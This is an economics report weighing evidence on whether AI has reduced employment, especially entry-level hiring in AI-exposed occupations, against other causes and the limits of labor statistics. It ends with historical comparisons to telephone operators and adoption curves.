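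Frank and colleagues found some support for the interest-rate explanation. In their unemployment data, ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large and highly significant effect until they allowed AI-exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. The release then explained almost none of the remaining variation. But this test can't easily separate the effects of high rates from those of AI, because the two largely coincide. The data begin in 2015, and rates after ChatGPT's release were always well above their 2019 peak of about 2.4%.

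If interest rates were the main cause, employment should have fallen most in the occupations most sensitive to them. The ADP researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, tested this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), using earlier estimates by Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes. They found that occupations more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In the August 2026 version of their main study, controlling for rate sensitivity changed the estimated decline only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

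The sensitivity estimates behind this reply predate 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and cover workers of all ages. They could miss a collapse in hiring of young programmers when investors cut funding.

Tucker estimated how employment in each industry responds to unexpected changes in interest rates. Industries highly exposed to AI were not unusually sensitive to these changes. Rate shocks up to 2023 could account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025, or about three percentage points of the 12% fall Tucker estimated. The shocks could not explain why hires fell so quickly in the most exposed industries. In the ADP data, the gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

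### A market with little hiring

US employers have been hiring few people but also laying off few. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens argue that this "low-hire, low-fire" market hurts young adults first because they depend on new vacancies.

Iscenko and Curto Millet show how large this effect could be. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay level because younger workers age into them.

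A general hiring freeze could create a gap between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Suppose accountants start work at 22 and plumbers at 18, and employers stop hiring both for a year. The number of accountants aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%. The number of plumbers that age doesn't change, because last year's 21-year-olds replace those who turn 26. A comparison of the two occupations would show a large relative decline among young accountants, even though AI didn't cause it.

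Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether a general hiring freeze could explain the gap in employment between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI. They looked at people aged 18 to 21 and, separately, at occupations where few workers have degrees. In both groups, more and less exposed workers start at more similar ages, so a general freeze should produce a smaller gap. They still found a similar gap, although the sample aged 18 to 21 is small and its figures are volatile. They also concluded that employers had cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to replace those who leave or move into an older age group.

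Young people's problems extend well beyond occupations exposed to AI. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*, by Ozimek and Goldschlag, employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults at every level of education than for other workers. AI is unlikely to be a direct cause for those who would never have worked in an office. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty facing young graduates to weak hiring, and finds no large AI-related job losses in high-tech industries.

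But blaming the fall in entry-level jobs on a shortage of hiring partly restates the problem. Another post from the Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* acknowledges that this is not a normal business cycle. If some firms are hiring less because they expect AI to do more of the work, AI is one cause of the slowdown.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, by Rodgers and Kassens, also tries to separate AI from general demand for workers. It attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment in seven central and southern states to "AI job demand". According to CIO Dive, they counted a posting as an AI job if it required skills such as machine learning or generative AI. They were measuring changes in the skills employers want, so the result doesn't mean that AI replaced young workers. They noted that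 the data can't show whether firms are automating work.

### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that working from home has made junior employees a worse investment. A new employee learns partly by watching colleagues and asking questions, and managers find it harder to supervise people they rarely see. One study they cite found that engineers who sat near their teammates received 18% more feedback.

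In their model, the value of a junior employee to a firm is:

V = (surplus + λ × value of a senior) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

The surplus is what the junior produces in a year, minus pay and the cost of supervision. Juniors become senior at rate λ and leave at rate δ, and r is the discount rate. Suppose the surplus is $5,000, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.20. The junior is then worth $60,000. If remote work slows learning so that λ drops to 0.15, the junior's value falls to $50,000. If supervision also costs an extra $4,000 a year, the value falls to $40,000, and the firm would hire fewer juniors even without AI.

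To test this, Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured AI exposure with the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and remote work by the share of an occupation's postings that offered it in 2021 and 2022. Occupations' rankings on the two measures have a correlation of 0.77, so in a study that includes only AI exposure, an effect of remote work could look like an effect of AI.

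The table's results by state and occupation show how many percentage points the junior share of new hires fell after 2022 for each standard deviation of exposure.

| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

Most of the apparent AI effect disappears once remote work is in the same regression. In the posting data, the AI estimate changes sign.

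Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, and their estimate fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. They also found that among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, the occupations more exposed to AI did worse. If remote work were the whole explanation, AI exposure should make little difference in these jobs.

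The two teams measured different outcomes, which could explain some of their disagreement but not all of it. Lambert and Schindler studied the share of new hires who are junior, which can fall because firms hire more senior people. The ADP team's main result is about how many young people firms employ. But when the ADP team repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share after they accounted for remote work.

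The two teams also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler's data come mostly from online résumés, and a data company assigns each job a level based on its title and the person's work history. ADP's records contain ages but not that measure of seniority, so the team using them counted young workers instead. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer may therefore be junior only in the first study, and a 25-year-old team leader only in the second. Online résumés also cover professionals better than other workers. Nobody has yet applied both definitions to the same people to see how much the difference matters.

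These comparisons may also favor remote work as the explanation because Lambert and Schindler measured what employers actually offered, whereas the AI scores estimate what the technology could do. When two causes overlap, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that random errors in the AI scores were very unlikely to produce their result. They didn't simulate systematic errors, such as giving the same score to jobs where AI replaces people and jobs where it helps them.

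Lambert and Schindler also found that firms offering remote work in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from early-career workers by about one percentage point more than similar firms that didn't. This is more direct evidence than an exposure score. But some of the effect could still come from AI, because the ADP team cites research suggesting that firms with remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later, and Lambert and Schindler matched firms by their exposure to AI, not by whether they used it.

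### Education

Young people who were in school or college during the pandemic may have learned less, making employers more reluctant to hire new graduates. AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a resulting fall in hiring could look like an effect of AI. To test this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers in each occupation who had a college degree in 2017.

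The table gives the estimated decline, in percentage points, for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed.

| Controls | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work offered in postings | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| College share | 9.1 | 5.9 |
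| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Controlling for college share halves the estimate in the first sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the second, where it is no longer statistically significant. With all three controls, the first estimate isn't significant either. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a relative decline of about 19 points to a gain of about three, so it is consistent with both no effect and the full 18-point decline.

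Whether the 18 or the 9 is closer to the effect of AI depends on why college share matters. If employers cut hiring of all graduates because of worse schooling, controlling for college share correctly removes a decline that AI didn't cause. But if AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, as the ADP team suggests, college share is another measure of exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes part of AI's effect.

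The data can't easily separate these possibilities. Researchers would ideally compare graduates in highly exposed jobs with graduates in the least exposed ones, but hardly any graduate jobs have low exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth, college graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation.

The results differ between occupations with many graduates and those with few. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment generally fell, with only small differences by AI exposure, which fits a problem affecting all graduates. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed. Worse college education can't explain that difference, although some of the exposed occupations, such as file clerks, may have been shrinking for other reasons.

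Frank and colleagues found evidence against the idea that AI has made textbook knowledge less valuable. They used university syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster. But the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and students who choose these courses may differ from others in ways that help them find work.

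### Tax and offshoring

Starting in 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to deduct research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of immediately. If a startup earned $1 million, spent it all on developers and could deduct only a fifth of that spending in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 despite having made no profit. The change gave firms a reason to hire fewer developers at about the time entry-level jobs began to fall.

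Frank and colleagues list the tax change as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. If it explained most of the decline, the gap should shrink when researchers leave out software. The ADP estimate hardly changed without computer occupations and was only slightly smaller without technology firms. These results also count against the idea that the decline is mostly a correction after technology firms overhired during the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of new hires fell in Britain, Canada and Australia at about the same time, which a US tax rule can't explain.

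Offshoring could have affected all four countries. Once a company's staff work from home, it may realize that someone abroad could do the same job for less. US payroll records would then show fewer young workers, even though people were still doing the same amount of work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that offshoring can't be the whole explanation because the gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home. This test is weak because their list of such jobs includes bookkeeping clerks, and companies can send bookkeeping abroad. A better test would compare firms' hiring at home with their hiring in other countries, but ADP's US records don't cover hiring abroad.

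### Could AI have cut hiring so soon?

According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Businesses couldn't build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March of that year, and OpenAI didn't release a version with security guarantees for companies until August. For AI to have caused that early part of the decline, firms across the country would have had to reorganize their work within about six months, using models that often produced false information.

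In late 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. If those businesses employed 6% of the young workers in exposed jobs at large firms, they would have had to cut 83% of those workers to reduce the total at large firms by 5%. The survey's narrow question missed some AI use, but even if firms using AI employed 15% of these workers, they would have had to cut a third of them to cause the same drop.

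Employers could have cut entry-level hiring before they adopted AI, because training a graduate is worthwhile only if there will be work for them later. ChatGPT's release may have made employers expect less of that work. Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell abruptly at the release, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries. A sudden change in expectations could explain that drop. Interest rate increases explain it less well because they began eight months earlier.

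However, there is little direct evidence that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI. In the randomized experiment on employers' beliefs, learning more about AI's abilities did not change employers' hiring plans. In the Census survey in late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses expected to use AI in production within six months. Others might have expected to use it later, but it seems unlikely that many had already stopped hiring because of it. Anticipation of ChatGPT also can't explain why postings began to fall in spring 2022.

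The timing objection is much weaker for the later part of the decline. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* finds that the overall mix of postings shifted away from exposed jobs only after the third quarter of 2023, around when AI products for businesses arrived. The ADP estimates with the broadest controls also became statistically significant only in 2024. If the 19% shortfall grew steadily, about a third of it had developed by the start of 2024. AI could have caused much of the rest even if it caused none of that third.

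## How large must job loss be before national statistics show it?

AI could put several hundred thousand Americans out of work in a year without clearly moving the national unemployment rate. The rate has to change by almost 0.3 percentage points over a year, or about 480,000 people, before the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the change as statistically significant. The threshold is much higher for smaller groups. Since 2022, unemployment has risen about as much in the occupations least exposed to AI as in the most exposed, although some evidence suggests that people from exposed jobs now have more trouble finding work. Employers blamed AI for about 142,000 of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026, but they have reasons both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it.

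### What the household survey can detect

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. People without a job count as unemployed only if they were available for work and had looked for it in the previous four weeks. The CPS also records age and occupation, so economists can use it to look for displacement among groups such as young programmers. The headline monthly jobs figure comes from a separate survey of employers, which covers far more workers but doesn't record their ages or occupations.

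The table shows how much unemployment had to change between November 2024 and November 2025 for the change to be statistically significant at the 90% confidence level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test*.

| Group | Unemployment rate, November 2025 | Change needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 4.6% | 0.28 |
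| Bachelor's degree or higher, 25 and over | 2.9% | 0.34 |
| High school diploma only, 25 and over | 4.4% | 0.62 |
| No high school diploma, 25 and over | 6.8% | 1.49 |
| Teenagers | 16.3% | 2.56 |

Finance executives in the CFO Survey expected AI to reduce US employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026. If that left 500,000 more people unemployed and nothing else changed, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.29 percentage points, barely enough to be significant. In practice, some of them would find other work or stop looking, so the rise would be smaller.

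Economists studying AI usually want to look at much narrower groups. Consider an illustrative group with 600 respondents, perhaps people in their early twenties in highly exposed occupations. If the survey were a simple random sample, its estimate of the group's employment would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4%. But the CPS interviews whole households in selected areas, and people who live together or nearby tend to resemble each other. Their answers therefore contain less information than those of 600 unrelated people. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. If it is 1.5:

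Standard error = √(1.5 ÷ 600) = 5%

A comparison between two months contains chance errors from both, so the standard error of the change is 5% × √2, or about 7%. The change must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 14%, to be significant at the 95% level, and about 12% at the Bureau's 90% level. An 11% fall, the size ADP's payroll records show for young workers' employment in exposed occupations, would not be significant at either level.

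This calculation assumes that different people answer each month, but households take part for four months, leave for eight and return for another four. Up to three-quarters of respondents are therefore the same from one month to the next, which makes estimates of short-term changes more precise. Nobody who answered in November 2022 was still in the survey in 2026, so the overlap doesn't help measure the change over the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

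### What pooling months gains and costs

Economists can reduce the error by averaging several months. If the group had 600 new respondents every month, a year's data would contain 7,200, and a change of 4% between two separate years would be significant at the 95% level. But each household can answer up to four times in a year, so the sample would include only about 2,000 different people. If their repeated answers added no information, the change would have to be nearly 8%. The true threshold is between these two figures.

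Averaging data over several months makes it harder to tell when a change happened. Suppose the group's employment drops by 12% in January and stays there. A 12-month average falls by about 1% each month from January and reflects the full drop only in December, so on a chart the sudden drop looks like a gradual decline over a year. Averages that include October 2025 also lack that month's data, because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting it.

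The American Community Survey is much larger, but it is annual, so it can't show in which month a decline began either.

### Is the mix of occupations changing faster?

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, looks for disruption across all occupations at once. It uses a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The standard formula is:

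D = ½ × Σ|sₒₜ − sₒ₀|

Here sₒ₀ is occupation o's share of employment at the start and sₒₜ is its share later. Suppose a town has 200 clerks, 100 programmers and 700 nurses, and later has 170 clerks, 90 programmers and 740 nurses. The shares have changed by 3, 1 and 4 percentage points. D is half their sum, so 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Budget Lab reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread in the workplace. They also found no clear relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. They argue in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations at greatest risk.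 In early 2026, the Budget Lab was still describing the labor market as largely stable (Fortune, 2026).

The index is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but it could easily miss displacement on the scale that payroll records suggest. In the ADP data, the shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is about 0.9% of all jobs. Even if all of those people had moved to a different kind of work, D would have risen by less than one point. Growth in older workers' employment in the same occupations would have made the rise even smaller, because the index doesn't separate workers by age.

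Sampling error also pushes the index up, because the index adds the size of every change and ignores its direction. Two random samples of 60,000 workers each, drawn from an unchanged workforce spread evenly over 400 occupations, would give a D of almost 5% on average. Comparing today's index with earlier periods removes some of this upward bias, since the older samples had sampling error too.

### Has unemployment risen more in exposed occupations?

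In 2025, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group found in CPS data that unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. Brookings says this held broadly across several exposure scores. SIEPR extended their analysis into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

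A difference of 0.08 points is too small to mean anything. High school graduates with no college education also make up about a fifth of the labor force, and their unemployment rate has to change by about 0.6 points over a year to be statistically significant in monthly data. SIEPR's quarterly figures are more precise, but they could still miss a real difference of a few tenths of a point.

The CPS also classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the one they want. If a computer science graduate works in a café while applying for programming jobs and then loses the café job, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker. The lack of programming jobs therefore appears as unemployment in an occupation with low exposure to AI. If the graduate had never worked, the survey would record no occupation.

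A comparison of occupations leaves out people without a usable occupation in the data, who are mostly new entrants to the labor force. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, calculated that this group accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.7-point rise in the unemployment rate between November 2022 and May 2026. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, some of its effect should appear in this group.

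### Fewer people finding work

Economists can avoid some of these problems by following people as they enter work, lose it or look for it. Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas did this in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, using 12-month averages of CPS data. They sorted occupations into thirds by AI exposure. The share of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

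Atkinson and Yamco don't specify whether these are shares of all employment or of the age group's employment, but their other figures imply that they mean the age group's. They estimate that the fall would add only 0.1 points to the national unemployment rate if everyone affected became unemployed. People aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force, and 9% of 0.9 points is 0.08 points, which rounds to 0.1. If the figures were shares of all employment, the effect would be around ten times as large.

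The share fell by 5.5% in proportional terms. That is close to the smallest fall that a year of pooled data can detect, although the group studied is probably larger than the 600 people in the example.

Their evidence on how the share fell agrees with the payroll records. The proportion of young people entering the labor force who found exposed work in their first month has dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while the equivalent rate for the least exposed jobs has held steady. Young people already in exposed occupations had not become more likely to move into unemployment.

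Ahn and Carollo, of the Federal Reserve Board, studied workers of all ages using data up to mid-2026. They combined an exposure score for each worker's occupation with a measure of AI adoption in the worker's industry, based on job postings that ask for AI skills. Workers who were high on both measures still had lower unemployment than others. But since late 2022, their unemployment rate had risen more and their chance of finding a job had fallen more, with little difference in how often they lost one.

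A lower job-finding rate can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. If s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work, unemployment settles at:

Unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

With s at 1.25% and f at 30%, the rate is 4.0%. If f drops to 28.5% and s stays the same, the rate rises to 4.2%.

Ahn and Carollo used a more elaborate version of this formula to estimate the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate with the effects of the business cycle removed. They found that it had risen by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people, since language models arrived, though they stress that this is very uncertain. A second method gave 0.1 to 0.15 points. Even a 0.2-point change would not be statistically significant in the published unemployment rate.

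These results don't fully match those of the other CPS studies. Atkinson and Yamco found that unemployed young people from exposed jobs found work about as easily as other unemployed young people. SIEPR found no extra rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo's use of industry adoption could explain the difference if AI reduces hiring mainly where firms have adopted it. Their estimate could also reflect other causes, such as the retreat from remote work, which affected many of the same people. Ahn and Carollo also report recent signs that job-finding among the most affected workers is recovering, which would be surprising if displacement were accelerating.

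### Counting layoffs directly

States record everyone who applies for unemployment insurance, so claims data avoid the problem of small samples. A California study by Hyman and others (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, used these records and found evidence, though only suggestive, of higher layoff rates in jobs exposed to AI. This is one of the few signs that AI may have raised layoffs as well as reducing hiring.

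Unemployment claims still miss many people. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a finding that most unemployed people in 2022 did not apply for benefits. Freelancers and graduates looking for a first job usually can't claim them. Claims also rise and fall with natural disasters, the seasons and the wider economy, so a change in the total is weak evidence about AI's effects.

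Layoff notices give earlier warning because US law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. But a company that dismisses 30 people from a large office, or stops replacing those who leave, doesn't have to file a notice. Federal law doesn't require employers to say whether AI was responsible, although New York added a question about it to its own form in 2025.

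The best-known count of layoffs blamed on AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It collects employers' announcements of job cuts and the reasons they give. The table combines the firm's totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with AI figures from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The row for August to October is what remains after subtracting the other periods.

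| Period in 2026 | Announced job cuts | Blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The monthly count of job cuts that employers blame on AI is too erratic to show the pace of displacement. It reached a record 38,579 in May but was only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so the swings mostly reflect when a few large companies announce cuts.

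An announcement can also come years before the jobs disappear. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firms citing AI that month included consumer goods makers and insurers, and they linked it to long-term plans. A count by announcement date puts all of those cuts in November.

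### Do employers exaggerate AI's part?

A chief executive may prefer to tell investors that AI is making the company more efficient than to admit that sales are weak or that it hired too many people. Critics call this "AI washing". Challenger's figures record only the reason an employer gives, which nobody checks. An economist at Lightcast told Human Resources Director that the firm's labor market data show no sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale.

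Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI. A software firm that dismisses 500 people and spends their salaries on data centers might truthfully name AI as the reason, but this isn't displacement as defined here, because no AI system does their work. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, has suggested that AI spending is taking the money for jobs whether or not AI replaces the people who did them.

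Other companies have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI, because doing so can anger employees and customers and attract politicians' attention. Amazon attributed large cuts to reducing bureaucracy while it was investing heavily in AI, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that was the whole explanation. Jobs that disappear without an announcement are a bigger omission. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, points out that this count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

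It's hard to say which bias is larger. Announced cuts blamed on AI averaged about 12,900 a month in 2026, less than 1% of the 1.8 million layoffs and discharges that US employers made in June. Even if the true number were several times higher or lower, it would still be a small share of all layoffs. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that AI's net effect as of June was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected industries. The two figures are similar, but this is weak confirmation because the first counts announced layoffs and the second estimates a net change in employment, which includes jobs employers never filled.

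### Why the national totals can't settle it

US payrolls fell by an estimated 6,000 in November 2026, but the margin of error on a monthly change is about 122,000. The true figure could plausibly be between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the 90,000 gain analysts had forecast. A reduction of 11,000 jobs a month would be too small to detect in any single report.

AI is also creating jobs that offset losses in total employment. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centers has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the wider construction trend would predict. Lichtenberg notes that this work ends when the buildings are finished. Until then, AI could displace office workers with little change in total employment, even though few of them are likely to become electricians.

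Unemployment, at 4.0% in November, is low partly because fewer people are looking for work. The labor force shrank by one million over the previous year, according to Rainey. Payrolls had grown by an average of only 47,000 a month over the previous three months. With net immigration near zero, this was enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising, the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). When the labor force was growing faster, such weak job growth would have raised unemployment. A steady unemployment rate in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against displacement than it would have been a few years ago.

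If AI replaces workers, output per hour should rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This counts against very rapid displacement but doesn't rule out a smaller amount. If firms produced the same output with 0.4% fewer workers, as finance executives' forecasts for 2026 imply, productivity would rise by only 0.4%. Better equipment or stronger sales could easily raise it by as much, and AI can also raise productivity at a firm that keeps all its staff.

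Labor's share of income looks more alarming. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929 (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, International Business Times, 2026). Automation lowers this share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but anything else that makes profits grow faster than pay lowers it too. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought less even for workers who kept their jobs.

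## Did the spread of earlier technologies predict when jobs disappeared?

The spread of earlier technologies was a poor guide to when people lost jobs. The United States had more telephone operators in 1930 than in 1920, although by then callers could dial for themselves on about a third of the main network's telephones. The number of bank tellers held up for four decades after the first cash machine, then fell by about a third in 15 years, largely because of online banking. AI needs less new equipment than these technologies did, so some of the delays should be shorter. But firms can also adopt AI without replacing anybody, which makes adoption figures an even weaker basis for forecasting job loss.

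### Extending an adoption curve

Forecasts often start from a diffusion curve, which tracks the share of possible users who have adopted a technology. Many of these curves are S-shaped, because adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

- share is the proportion of possible users who have adopted by time t.
- K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off.
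- t0 is the midpoint, when the share is half of K and is growing fastest.
- r sets the speed. A larger r makes the curve steeper.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The economist Zvi Griliches made this curve standard with *Hybrid Corn* (1957), his study of how US farmers adopted a more productive kind of seed. He fitted a separate curve to each region and found that farmers adopted sooner and faster where the seed was more profitable. Hybrid corn suited the method unusually well. Farmers could plant it without big changes in how they worked, as Feigenbaum and Gross point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). Griliches also had data up to the 1950s, when nearly all the corn in states such as Iowa was hybrid, so he could see where adoption had leveled off.

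Nobody can see the ceiling for AI yet. In BTOS, the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 25.0% in late October 2026. For any ceiling above 25%, there is a logistic curve that passes exactly through both figures. To find it, we can rearrange the formula:

ln(share ÷ (K − share)) = r(t − t0)

With a ceiling of 100%, the left side rises by 0.47 in 11.5 months, from ln(17.3 ÷ 82.7), or −1.56, to ln(25 ÷ 75), or −1.10, so r is about 0.49 a year. When 40% of firms use AI, the left side will be −0.41. Rising that further 0.69 takes 17 months at the same speed. The table compares this curve with one that has a ceiling of 50%.

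| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (r), per year | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Share in April 2026 (actual: 19.8%) | 20.4% | 20.6% |
| Midpoint | January 2029 | October 2026 |
| Reaches 40% | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| Share in October 2031 | 79% | 48% |

The curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% reach 40% adoption eight months apart, but by late 2031 they differ by 31 percentage points. Adoption has just passed its fastest growth if the ceiling is 50%, but won't reach it for more than two years if the ceiling is 100%. We can't tell from the survey which ceiling is right, because the curves differ by only 0.2 points in April 2026 and a single survey has a margin of error of at least half a point. A 35% ceiling fits the April figure almost as well, and adoption would then never reach 40%.

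Sampling error alone makes the dates uncertain. If the first figure was half a percentage point too low and the second was too high by the same amount, the curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches 40% in July 2028 instead of March. If the errors went the other way, it reaches 40% in January.

Forecasters can't get the ceiling from firms' own plans either, because BTOS covers plans for only the next six months. Even if they knew the ceiling, they could predict only when firms would adopt AI. To predict when jobs would disappear, they would also have to assume that job loss follows adoption after a fixed interval, and the record of earlier technologies doesn't support that assumption.

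### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the US telephone network, and its operators connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889 that let callers reach each other without an operator. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

AT&T was slow to replace its operators even though it had plenty of capital and engineers and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross searched the company's archives for the reason and found that connecting calls was tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators also timed calls for billing, helped people who didn't know a number and handled emergencies. Before it could replace them, AT&T had to supply new telephones and directories, change how it billed customers and teach the public to dial. Callers in big cities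 had always asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T also had to put letters on the dial so they could spell it.

The early switches weren't good enough to justify the change. Tests in the 1900s showed no real savings, and AT&T's engineers didn't recommend dial service until 1917, and then only for large cities. Machines saved more money there because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of subscribers. A city with 45,000 telephones has about a billion possible connections, and operators often had to pass a call through several switchboards. Small towns didn't have this problem, so machines saved them much less. At many exchanges, automation wasn't worthwhile until the exchange grew or the equipment improved.

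Once a telephone exchange was ready, switching it to dial took a few minutes. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

For years, these losses did not show up in national figures. The table combines census counts of operators in the telephone industry with the share of telephones on AT&T's network that had dials.

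| | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones with dials | Almost none | 32% | 60% |
| All operators | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
| White, American-born women aged 16–25 | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |
| All other operators | 42,400 | 74,300 | 110,200 |

Between 1920 and 1930, the number of telephone operators grew by 35% because the network was growing quickly. An economist with only the national total would have found no sign of displacement, even though it was already severe in the cities that had switched to dial. In the 1930s, the total fell by 16%, but the number of young women fell by 61% while the number of other operators rose by almost half. Some of that rise came from young operators growing older, and dial exchanges still needed experienced staff for long-distance calls and other complicated work. The Great Depression probably added to the operators' losses. ADP's payroll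 records show a similar but much smaller split by age in the occupations most exposed to AI.

A logistic curve would have forecast the later spread of dial telephones surprisingly well. A curve drawn through the figures for 1930 and 1940, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 99% in 1976, two years before AT&T finished converting to dial. It fits the early years badly, putting 1% of telephones on dial in 1897. But the curve does not indicate that employment would grow during the first third of the transition.

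Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 individual operators from one census to the next, using genealogists' family trees because most women changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched to dial were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to have any job. Operators who found other work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

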